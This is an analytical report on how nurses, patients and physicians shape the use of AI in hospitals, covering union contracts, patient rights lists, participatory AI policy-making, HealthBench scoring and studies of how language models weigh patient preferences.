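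*The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces National Nurses United's position to 2004, when Kaiser Permanente, a large health system based in California, introduced electronic records from Epic. Nurses found that the software was starting to influence discharge times and staffing, which staff had previously decided. Most US unions ask for a role in introducing AI rather than opposing it. National Nurses United accepts that AI might help its members, but it is much more hostile than most unions to the way hospitals have used it so far.

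It also has jobs to protect. The company Hippocratic AI has offered software "nurses" for $9 an hour, while a registered nurse earns about $40. The first right in the bill, to in-person care from a licensed professional, would protect patients from a cheap substitute and nurses from losing work. Those interests usually coincide, but they did not for the mother in the maternal health study who wished for a chatbot during night feeds, when no nurse would have come.

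The union wants clinicians and patients to have access to "the rationale" behind a language model's output in a form they can understand. A model's explanations can be convincing but untrue, so a vendor could meet this demand as worded and still give a nurse false confidence. The union's demand to see the clinical research behind a recommendation is more useful, because a nurse can check whether anyone tested the tool on patients like hers.

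The American Nurses Association, a professional association, took a milder approach. On 22 April 2026, it brought together leaders from practice, education, research, regulation, industry and policy, and it called the results consensus findings (American Nurses Association, 2026). The findings include significant risks to patients and nurses, but the association also plans a "Nursing AI Playbook" to help hospitals introduce the technology, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. Two years earlier, the union National Nurses United had issued a press release calling for "an immediate pause" in response to its own survey.

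### Who can refuse AI or overrule it

Suppose that a patient does not want AI involved in her diagnosis, or that a nurse thinks a risk score is wrong. These are the closest answers in each list, shortened:

| Who wrote the list | Closest answer |
|---|---|
| World Health Organization | Humans should stay in control of medical decisions |
| National Academy of Medicine | Organisations should engage the people AI affects |
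| Joint Commission and CHAI | Hospitals should inform patients, and ask for consent where appropriate |
| *PREFER-IT* | Ethical and legal accountability |
| The Light Collective | Patients can opt out of AI-generated decisions or appeal them |
| National Nurses United | Patients must opt in to AI diagnosis and treatment, and nurses can override AI without being disciplined |
| American Nurses Association | Nurses have the final authority in care decisions |

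The committees mostly describe what institutions should do, while patients and nurses describe what an individual is allowed to do. The individual rules are more useful at the bedside, because a nurse who has read only that humans should stay in control still doesn't know whether she has that authority herself.

The choice between an opt-out and an opt-in rule can affect many people. If a hospital sends 1,000 patients a form about an AI tool, and 100 object, 600 agree and 300 never reply, it can use the tool for 900 of them under an opt-out rule but only 600 under an opt-in rule. Most who don't reply probably have no strong view, but some will not have understood the form.

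An opt-in rule for all AI diagnosis and treatment would be hard to apply. Software has helped doctors read heart tracings for years, and an unconscious patient in the emergency department cannot opt in. The union makes no exception for either case. The Light Collective's rule is easier to apply because a hospital can act first and the patient can appeal later, although an appeal does little good after an operation. Like the activists, the Australian citizens' jury asked for a right to refuse.

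For nurses, the most important words in the union's bill are "without the threat of discipline or discharge". Many hospitals would agree that a nurse may disagree with a computer, but she may still hesitate if she must justify every disagreement in writing and her manager counts them. In a survey reported by National Nurses United, 29% of nurses said they could not override the software when they disagreed with it. The true share may be lower, because a union asking nurses about AI is likely to hear from those with complaints, but being unable to override the software is a problem in any hospital where it happens.

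The American Nurses Association's rule is broader, since it gives nurses final authority in *all* care decisions. Read literally, this would put them above physicians, which is almost certainly not the intention. Duke, by contrast, explicitly told nurses using Sepsis Watch not to diagnose sepsis themselves. The association's rule is also weaker in one respect, because it does not protect a nurse whose employer punishes her for using her authority.

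Neither rule covers cases where the tool was right and the nurse was wrong. In Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, complained of so many false alarms that it was hard to tell which alerts were accurate. Under those conditions, a nurse will sometimes dismiss a real emergency. In the same article, Michelle Collins, dean of a nursing college, points out that people aren't perfect either and says it would be foolish to reject the technology completely. A hospital could let nurses override the tool without discipline and still record each override to learn whether the nurses or the software were right more often.

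### One word, several demands

Every list includes fairness, equity or bias, which is also the most common concern in academic work on the subject. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 studies. Seven were mainly about bias and fairness, more than any other topic, and only one was mainly about patients' autonomy.

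The lists differ, however, on what fairness requires. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to check tools for bias, so that a model does not make more mistakes for some groups than for others. The Light Collective also wants patients to share in the profits and other benefits from their data. An AI scribe that works equally well for every accent could meet the first standard but fail the second if the company trained it on patients' conversations and gave them nothing in return.

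Views on transparency vary in a similar way. The Light Collective treats notice about AI as a right. *Patient Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an expert body on patient safety, also tells patients to demand notice, but adds that it may become less necessary as generative AI becomes routine. The experts seem to regard notice as a way of handling something new, but a patient who wants to know who is advising her might want it more as AI spreads. Nurses also want to know what data their employer collects about them and whether anyone sells it.

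Some demands appear only in principles written by patients or workers. Patients asked for a right to sue, a share of the benefits and control of governance. Nurses asked for protection from discipline, the right to refuse surveillance at work, and bargaining over a technology before the hospital selects it. They also insisted that no tool replaces adequate staffing. The National Academy of Medicine includes the workforce in its commitments, but the commitment is for organisations to improve workers' well-being, which a hospital can do without giving them any say.

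Nearly all these demands would cost a hospital or vendor money or reduce its control. The committees may have left them out for this reason more than out of ignorance. A committee that includes health systems and technology companies needs a text they can all accept, and few of them would agree to a principle that exposes them to lawsuits.

### Why a contract binds an employer

Nobody can sue a hospital just for ignoring a published principle, because the hospital never promised to follow it. In a union contract, the employer and the union make promises to each other. In the US, most private employers whose workers have a union must negotiate with it in good faith about pay, hours and working conditions, and either side can enforce a signed agreement.

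To enforce a clause, a nurse or her union usually files a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer broke it. Managers and union representatives first try to settle the complaint. If they fail, the union can generally take the case to an arbitrator, a neutral person whose decision both sides have agreed in advance to accept. The arbitrator can order the employer to change its practice or pay. Courts seldom reconsider the merits of the decision, but they can enforce it.

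A New York case shows the system working on a different subject, nurse staffing. *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (Human Resources Director, July 2026) reported that a court had upheld an award against the hospital for having too few nurses. The award was possible because a clause in an earlier contract that would have blocked it had since been removed. Even a well-written principle about safe staffing would not have produced the award.

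The Scandinavian unions that gave rise to participatory design also won their say over computers through agreements with employers. American nurses now have a growing number of such clauses in their contracts. In October 2024, nurses at 17 hospitals run by HCA Healthcare, one of the largest US hospital companies, approved three-year contracts after authorising strikes that they did not need to call. The contracts give nurses "a say" in introducing technology such as AI, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses at 17 HCA facilities in six states ratify new union contracts*. HCA told Becker's Hospital Review (*Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*) that it works closely with doctors and nurses on technology and wants to give them more time with patients.

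Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won provisions to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Kane, their union's executive director, called this a first in New York State. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, November 2026) covers a new contract at Allegheny General Hospital. Cathy Kennedy, a president of National Nurses United, told Healthcare Brew that staff nurses needed strong contract language on any technology that "came through the front doors".

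Employers' advisers think unions seek AI clauses for tactical reasons as well as out of concern for patients. LRI Online's *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare. Are You Ready?* (2026), written for management, predicts that unions will win AI clauses at a few hospitals, make them a standard demand and then use the issue to recruit. That may be accurate, since unions spread staffing demands in the same way, but a clause that helps a union can still protect patients.

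### What a clause can leave out

In 2025, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed terms on AI, which MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls the first comprehensive effort of its kind by a major health care employer. They set up a taskforce on technology and AI, but had different understandings of "inception", the point at which workers' involvement should begin. The difference matters because a contract binds an employer only to its exact words. Workers who join when managers first describe a problem can suggest hiring someone, but once managers have chosen a product, the discussion is mostly about training.

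One paragraph of the agreement, published by the member union UNAC/UHCP (2026), covers AI that monitors productivity or performance. Kaiser "will inform the union" of any new technology of this kind. Informing counts as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder of participation, even when the promise to inform is binding. The same paragraph leaves disputes to local contracts and excludes them from the national agreement's procedures, so a worker's options if Kaiser breaks the promise may depend on where she works.

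Nurses who advise Kaiser patients by phone complained about monitoring ahead of contract talks in 2026. Kaiser replied, in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026), that it does not judge staff by average call length and that people oversee its contact-centre tools.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*, a nurse said that hospitals with a duty to announce new AI "don't always follow the rules". The union can file a grievance, but only after it finds out about the tool. Michigan's hospital association denied that AI is surveillance and said that hospitals use it to improve patients' outcomes.

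The most serious dispute so far is at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx. Its nurses approved a contract with AI safeguards on 14 February 2026 after a strike, according to the health care news site AJMC (2026). By July, their union had accused Montefiore of replacing 12 nurses with AI software. These nurses read patients' charts and argued with insurers that refused to pay for care. The union, the New York State Nurses Association, also objected in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) that private records would go to a company connected to the data firm Palantir. Local politicians joined the nurses at a virtual press conference, as the Bronx Times reported in *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*.

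The union says the layoffs broke the new contract. Montefiore calls its claims "inaccurate and misleading" and says the change affected a nonclinical paperwork programme, according to The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help*. The dispute could depend largely on whether the safeguards cover only bedside care or any nursing job. The nurses had used decades of bedside experience to judge which refusals were wrong, so their work was clinical in at least one sense. Stanford's ethics lab had worried that staff might miss invented facts in AI-drafted appeals, and that risk grows if a hospital removes its experienced reviewers.

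Patients are not parties to any of these contracts. If Montefiore's software misses a good argument for covering a patient's treatment, she can't file a grievance over it, though the nurses may be able to file one over their jobs. The Light Collective's right of action would fill that gap only if legislators created it.

### Sixteen nurses and a scheduling system

In November 2026, AI Now published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study of how these tools affect nurses at work. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines real nurses' experiences. She had asked for the night off, but all week she could find nobody with the power to override the scheduling software. During the shift she corrects AI-written summaries of patients' charts, and an older man throws a shoe at the screen showing an "AI nurse" that cannot understand his accent.

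The researchers built an inventory of AI tools from focus groups, industry sources and news reports, and revised it after a workshop. They left out older scoring systems in which experts had set the points. They then examined Timpani, which schedules shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's charting tools. Only the charting tools are close to the language models that write notes and messages. Wells and Park argue that technical benchmarks are not enough to judge a tool, because it also changes who does what work and who has power over whom. They add that nurses often have no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

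The evidence comes from eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, all members of National Nurses United, according to a Chinese news brief, Gelonghui's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). Nurses said that Timpani had scheduled someone for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common such experiences are or compare types of hospital. They also dispute that the US has a shortage of nurses, and blame hospitals for employing too few to save money. The union has long held this view, and a sample drawn only from its members was unlikely to challenge it.

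HCA, which says it uses Timpani in more than 130 hospitals, replied that the opinions of 16 union members cannot measure how well the software works. It said Timpani had saved nurse managers a great deal of time. In its magazine, HCA quotes a coordinator in a neonatal intensive care unit who finds the system easy to use and says staff can enter time-off requests more easily.

Both accounts could be true, because the coordinator makes the schedules and the nurses in the focus groups have to work them. Software that fills a month of shifts in minutes saves the coordinator an afternoon, even if it gives a nurse a week of shifts she did not ask for. Another union, 1199SEIU, made similar complaints while bargaining with HCA in Florida. According to its *Workers Address Affordability Crisis & AI Overreach To Kick Off Contract Negotiations*, workers said that Timpani denied them paid leave and changed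 their shifts. A union has reasons to press such complaints during negotiations, but they still make it less likely that the problem was confined to 16 people.

Vendors have also defended their products with evidence that others would need to check. Later evaluations found that Epic's widely used sepsis predictor was much less accurate than advertised. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the tool and that a second version performs better.

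HCA is right that 16 people cannot establish how often its software fails. HCA presumably has records that could, including how many leave requests Timpani refused, and how many nurses worked six shifts in a row and how often units fell below planned staffing before and after the software was introduced. Nurses with a contractual say over new technology could ask for those figures in negotiations. But the 2024 agreements covered 17 hospitals, and even if all of them use Timpani, they make up only about 13% of the hospitals that do.

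## Participants' values in the rules and tests for language models

Nurses whose contract allows it can bargain with their hospital over how it uses a scheduling system, but a hospital that wants a language model to behave differently usually has to persuade the company that developed it. By the time a hospital signs a contract for a model, the developer has largely settled how cautious the model is and when it tells someone to see a doctor. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026 using GPT-5.2 models, which HIT Consultant reported it had developed over two years with a network of 260 physicians. Patients and clinicians can still influence developers' choices if they help write the rules for a model's behaviour or the tests developers use to judge its answers.

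### The participatory ceiling

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that other organisations adapt for their own products. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) reviewed how outsiders had contributed to such models and found that most had little power. Crowdworkers choose the better of two answers, but the developer sets the aims. Members of the public vote on rules, with no guarantee that the rules will change the model. In red teaming, outside experts try to make a model fail, and the developer decides how to respond. The review included the maternal health study, which Suresh and colleagues credited with raising larger questions, such as which uses are acceptable, but its participants had no control over any model either.

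They call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. First, few organisations can afford to build foundation models, and the companies that do have little incentive to share control, especially if they aren't liable for what happens when a hospital uses the product. Second, the models are supposed to work for everyone, but people give their best advice about places they know. A teacher can give detailed advice about a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but will struggle to say whether a language model should care more about being respectful or about conveying clear intentions. The second problem would remain if a university or a government built the model.

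Suresh and colleagues therefore recommend adding two layers above the foundation, which they name after parts of a floor. One of their examples is an AI scribe:

| Layer | What it contains | Who takes part | What they might do about a scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | A general model | The developer, with some outside input | Provide basic transcription and summarising |
| Subfloor | Shared data, adapted models, audits and rules for one field | Patient organisations, clinicians, non-profits, unions | Collect speech in many accents and test for known biases |
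| Surface | One tool in one place | A hospital's own patients and staff | Decide whether to use a scribe, and how patients can refuse it |

At the subfloor, a patient organisation in a mainly Black community might collect recordings of African American Language and ask Black midwives which errors would be most dangerous. An organisation of Asian-American immigrants might contribute other accents and idioms, and ask for tests on conversations about mental health. Together they could adapt a speech recogniser to work for both communities. A single clinic would have too few recordings to do this, and a general developer might not know which errors matter.

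Stanford's patient panel and the tools that hospitals designed with their users belong mostly to the surface layer. The subfloor is the more original idea, but the scribe example is hypothetical and works best if a hospital can choose the speech model inside its scribe. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't replace the speech model with one that a patient organisation has trained. But it could play the organisation's test recordings to three competing scribes and buy the one that makes the fewest dangerous errors.

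Suresh and colleagues also acknowledge that responsibility for harm would be unclear when three layers have contributed to a tool, and that much of the unpaid work could fall on people whom the health system already serves badly. They add that a company could use a subfloor to justify decisions it had already made.

### A policy on medical advice in two weeks

In 2023, OpenAI ran a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which supported experiments in public decision-making. In one of them, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, drafted a policy on how an AI assistant should handle requests for medical advice. They used Remesh, a website on which hundreds of people can answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. The process had five steps:

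1. About 250 people, selected to resemble the US population, learned about the issue, discussed it in writing and described what an assistant should do.
2. Software picked out answers with support across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turned them into draft clauses. The organisers chose which clauses to keep.
3. Experts whom the organisers knew suggested corrections and pointed out gaps.
4. Another 250 people commented on the revised policy and gave reasons for and against it, and the organisers revised it again.
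5. A further 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the whole policy.

This took about two weeks, and recruiting the participants cost $12,000. Citizens' assemblies can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

In the second step, the software ranked answers by "bridging agreement", which is an answer's level of support in the group that likes it least. Konya and colleagues also ran the process on vaccines, asking 273 people what an assistant should do when there is no medical consensus or there is widespread debate. Two answers each had 55% agreement overall. The first, to provide all the available information and refer people to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had 63% support among people aged 55 and over but only 46% among the youngest. The second, to say that there is a debate and set out the arguments, ranks higher because it had at least 51% support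 in every group shown.

This method prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but in medicine an answer that presents both sides may be popular with everyone even when scientists agree and only the public is divided. The experts in the third step could correct such an answer, so it matters that the organisers found them through their personal networks. The percentages are partly estimates, because each participant voted on only a small fraction of the answers and software inferred the other votes.

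The final medical policy had 75% support, and at least 70% in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. Support for its 11 clauses varied more. These are five of them, shortened:

| What the assistant should do | Support |
|---|---|
| Always make clear that it is not a medical professional and can make mistakes | 81% |
| Help the user call emergency services at once if a life is at risk | 79% |
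| Respond kindly in a mental health crisis and suggest a counsellor or helpline | 76% |
| Rank sources, from medical society guidelines down to doctors' opinions | 64% |
| Give no diagnosis or treatment advice in reply to general questions, but link to research | 63% |

The clause about not being a doctor was the most popular, yet participants in the maternal health study had complained that GPT-3.5 kept telling them to see one. A warning that sounds sensible to someone voting on a policy becomes tiresome by the fifth reading. Suresh and colleagues' point about abstract questions seems to apply here. The ranking of sources, however, looks like the work of experts, since few members of the public would have thought to put meta-analyses above single trials.

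Konya and colleagues do not report that OpenAI or any other developer adopted the policy. They said they hoped to work on policies for "real AI systems" next. Chatbots now urge people to call an ambulance, but this is not evidence that developers adopted the policy, because any doctor advising them would recommend the same thing. In a similar exercise described by Suresh and colleagues, Anthropic polled about 1,000 US adults on rules for a chatbot and trained a model on only the rules with broad agreement, dropping the controversial ones.

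### How physicians score an answer

Physicians have a more regular role at OpenAI than the public does. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, a global network of physicians reviews the models' answers, identifies failures and develops evaluation criteria. The best-known product of this kind of work is HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025 that contains 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring the model's next reply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

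Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is its total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an example with a medical assistant that their company makes. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed. The team has given replacement clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still dropping and the clinician doesn't know what to do. The assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor. It scored as follows:

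| Criterion | Points available | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

Only the positive points count towards the highest possible total:

(−10 + 7) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −3 / 25 = −0.12

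The scoring procedure sets negative results to 0. If the same reply had begun by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have scored 17 / 25 = 0.68. If it had given this instruction only at the end, it would have avoided the penalty without earning the 10 points, and scored 7 / 25 = 0.28.

These numbers reflect the physicians' values. Whoever wrote this rubric valued an early call for help above the correct dose. Another physician might reply that a clinician at the bedside has probably called for help already and needs the dose. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing test, criticizes HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for such weights and proposes generating the criteria automatically from medical guidelines instead. That would make a score easier to trace, but it would pass the value judgements to the people who write guidelines, and guidelines may include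 little about how to talk to a frightened patient.

Physicians also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each pairing of a reply with a criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. The disagreement rate was 30% on whether a model should have asked for more information and about 26% on emergency referrals.

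Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Missing information or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. OpenAI could therefore reduce the disagreement somewhat by writing fuller scenarios, but most of it would remain. Replacing some of the physicians with other physicians would probably change the scores very little. Including patients instead might change them more, but patients did not write the rubrics, and these data cannot show how they would have judged the replies.

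### Scores since 2025

HealthBench scores rose quickly. A chart published by OpenAI shows that its GPT-4o model scored 32.0% and its later o3 model 59.8%, although o3 scored only 31.6% on the 1,000 hardest conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the newest models in April 2025 scored higher than physicians who wrote their own replies, and that those physicians could no longer improve the models' replies by editing them.

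OpenAI followed this in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians only. It has 525 cases, and at least three physicians wrote and settled each rubric. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also collected answers from physicians in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and access to the web. Long answers can score well simply by covering more, so the test adjusts scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

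| Who or what answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The choice of cases should have favoured the physicians. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), about a third of the cases came from attempts to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included extra difficult conversations. But OpenAI also built the test it used to evaluate its own product.

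Oddly, specialists earned less than half the points under rubrics written by other physicians. This is perhaps because doctors answering a colleague leave out what the colleague already knows, and sensible omissions earn no points. If so, the rubrics describe a thorough written answer rather than what a good doctor would normally say. A hospital may want that thoroughness from software, but rewarding it is a choice about what counts as a good answer.

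Newer models have come out since April, including the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the launch scores no longer show what the best models can do. Other researchers have changed the scoring rules. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each and gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them, whereas HealthBench would give such a reply a low score. The stricter rule makes sense if an incomplete answer could mislead a doctor, but the designers had to judge that it could.

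### What patients want in a summary

Patients helped define a good answer in a smaller project from October 2025. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2025) were concerned that AI summaries of medical visits record the disease but leave out what matters to the patient. They interviewed ten patients, seven general practitioners and a district nurse in Devon, England.

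Older patients wanted their summaries to include daily routines, such as volunteering or checking their own blood pressure, and practical matters, such as depending on a friend for transport. Younger patients talked more about trauma, relationships and stress at work. The clinicians wanted this kind of information too, but kept brief. A cardiologist who knows that a patient relies on a neighbour's car might choose a treatment that needs fewer appointments.

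The researchers turned the interviews into written guidelines, which eight clinicians followed to write reference summaries of 88 recorded consultations about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The team used 16 of the consultations to refine its instructions to the language models and 72 to test five small open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. It chose open models because the recordings were sensitive. None of the five is comparable to the models at the top of the HealthBench tables.

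The best model scored only 0.21 out of 1 on an automatic measure of shared wording. This measure can understate a summary's quality, because phrases with similar meanings, such as "checks her blood pressure every morning" and "monitors BP daily", may share hardly any words. Human judgement was more informative. Two of the researchers compared each pair of summaries without knowing which one a person had written, on a scale from −5 (the clinician's was much better) to +5 (the model's was much better). A model lost three points for one invented fact and five for more than two, but the published rule doesn't cover exactly two. The models' summaries were about as complete and fluent as the clinicians', but less accurate and less patient-centred.

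The models therefore did worst on the quality that patients helped to define, and a test of fluency or completeness alone would have missed this weakness. But patients had less influence over the standard than its name suggests. The researchers took the five interview topics from existing frameworks, clinicians wrote all the example summaries, and no patient scored the results. Asking the ten patients to judge even a dozen summaries would have shown whether the guidelines captured what the patients meant.

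A summary also cannot include what nobody said, so a better scribe will not help if the doctor never asks what the patient cares about. The number of statements about the patient's life and values ranged from none to 16 per consultation.

### When a patient states a preference

A model can include a patient's wishes in its answer without letting them affect its advice. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this with two short cases from the notes of US patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added a sentence about what the patient wanted, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. There were 12 such statements and a control without one. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each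 answered every version once:

2 cases × 13 versions × 4 models = 104 answers

The models also rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. When the patient had stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 3.0 and the other two 2.0, so a hospital's choice of model could affect the advice given to such patients.

All four models reported taking the patient's values into account every time Basu supplied them. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible four, or 13% to 27% of the maximum (the paper also gives 3% to 7%, which does not match its own figures). For statements that should clearly have made the advice more or less aggressive, DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the right direction every time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

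Statements about autonomy had the smallest effect, 9% of the maximum, but the scale ran from gentler to more aggressive treatment, which made it a poor way to measure respect for autonomy. A patient who says that she wants to make the decision herself is asking the model to lay out the options, and Basu did not measure whether it did. A larger shift is also not always better, because someone with chest discomfort may need the same urgent test whether or not she likes hospitals.

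The study is a pilot, as Basu acknowledges, with only two cases, one answer per version and ratings from the models themselves. Its most useful finding for a hospital may be that none of the six ways Basu tried of changing the instructions to GPT-5.2 made a statistically significant difference. Telling it to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced their effect on the recommendation. Adding "consider the patient's preferences" to a hospital's instructions may therefore not solve the problem.

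### How much weight models give autonomy

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred the priorities of 12 models from their decisions in 50 dilemmas. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. Each case has two medically reasonable options and states what the patient or the patient's representative wants. One case is about whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Each model answered every case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered once.

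The researchers labelled each option according to whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or does not affect (0) each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. The involuntary hold promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice. For each principle, they subtracted the label of one option from that of the other to get a difference, *d*. They then looked for the four weights, *w*, that best explained all of a model's choices:

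log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*(autonomy) × *d*(autonomy) + the same product for each of the other three principles

If a model repeatedly chooses options that override the patient's wishes, its weight for autonomy falls. The researchers converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100, so a decision-maker with no preference among the four principles would have a weight of 25% for each.

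The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7%. Eight of the 12 models had overall priorities within the range of individual physicians', and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were closest to the physicians as a group. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

The exact percentages depend on who labelled the options. When other physicians labelled them again, they agreed with one another only 59% of the time, and with the new labels only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority. But GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its size. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and they are not a moral standard. Nobody put the dilemmas to patients, who might give autonomy more or less weight than their doctors do.

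Models were also far more consistent than physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of physicians chose the same option, but a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. If physicians split 55 to 45 on a dilemma that 1,000 patients face, about 450 patients would hear the minority view from their doctor, but almost none would if they all consulted the same model. Variation among doctors is not good in itself, since the advice may depend on who is on duty, but a patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can ask another. Asking the same model again will usually produce the same answer.

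The models usually mentioned values on both sides in their explanations before choosing. Basu found the same gap between what models write and what they recommend. A hospital therefore can't judge a model's respect for autonomy by reading a few thoughtful answers. It has particular reason to check GPT-5.2, which was among the outliers on autonomy here and gave the most aggressive default advice in Basu's pilot. OpenAI launched its hospital product with that model family, although the product may have instructions that change its behaviour, and all the models in both studies are now old.

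A fairly simple check is for the hospital to give a model the same case twice, changing only what the patient wants. When Chandak and colleagues reworded cases without changing their meaning, three leading models changed their choice less than 9% of the time. When they reversed the patient's values, the models changed their choice 23% of the time. Someone has to decide how often the choice *should* change, and a patient panel like Stanford's could do that before the hospital buys a model. Its members might agree that a man with chest pain should be told he needs a heart tracing even if he hates hospitals. They might also agree that an 85-year-old woman who would rather be at home than have another round of chemotherapy should get different advice from one who wants to live as long as possible.

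## Two objections: token participation and agreement without justification

If a patient panel decides how far a model should follow patients' wishes, the hospital can say that patients approved the tool. But some critics believe that panels and workshops mostly lend support to decisions other people have already made. Another objection is that even when a panel has real power, its members can all agree and still be wrong.

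### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against "participation-washing", in which organisers use people's involvement to make a project look more democratic than it is. They wrote for a workshop on participatory machine learning, so most of their readers already favoured involving people.

Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Much participation is unpaid work that people never agreed to do. Someone who picks out the traffic lights in an online security check is labelling data, and a nurse who works around a new system's faults is helping to make it usable. Consultation is usually short, and the experts can ignore what they hear. In cities that require a public workshop before granting a building permit, for example, the workshop can become a performance.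 Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage it.

Their best argument is about scale. Software makes money because a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost, but consulting people in each new place would be expensive. As sales grow, the share of affected people who had any say in the product shrinks. Suppose a company designs a scribe with ten patients at a clinic in Boston and then sells it to 500 hospitals. The ten patients may have had all the influence they wanted, but their approval means little to a patient in rural Texas whose accent the scribe has never processed.

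Sloane and colleagues make an argument without counting cases, so they cannot show how common participation-washing is. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes a precedent from the 1970s and 1980s, when large US corporations took up participatory design for office technology to improve quality and save time and money. The products got better, but the people who helped design them were unlikely to gain power, unlike the Scandinavian workers whose unions had negotiated agreements.

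### How much participants decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 papers by researchers who had involved people in designing an AI system, and interviewed 12 of those researchers. The projects were in health care, education, social welfare and other fields.

| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
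| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, its aims or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would have had no AI system to write about. The other figures are harder to explain this way. In 74 of the projects, the leaders also chose who took part.

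Most of the researchers interviewed wanted to do more, but managers' targets, short grants and the pressure to publish got in the way. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time.

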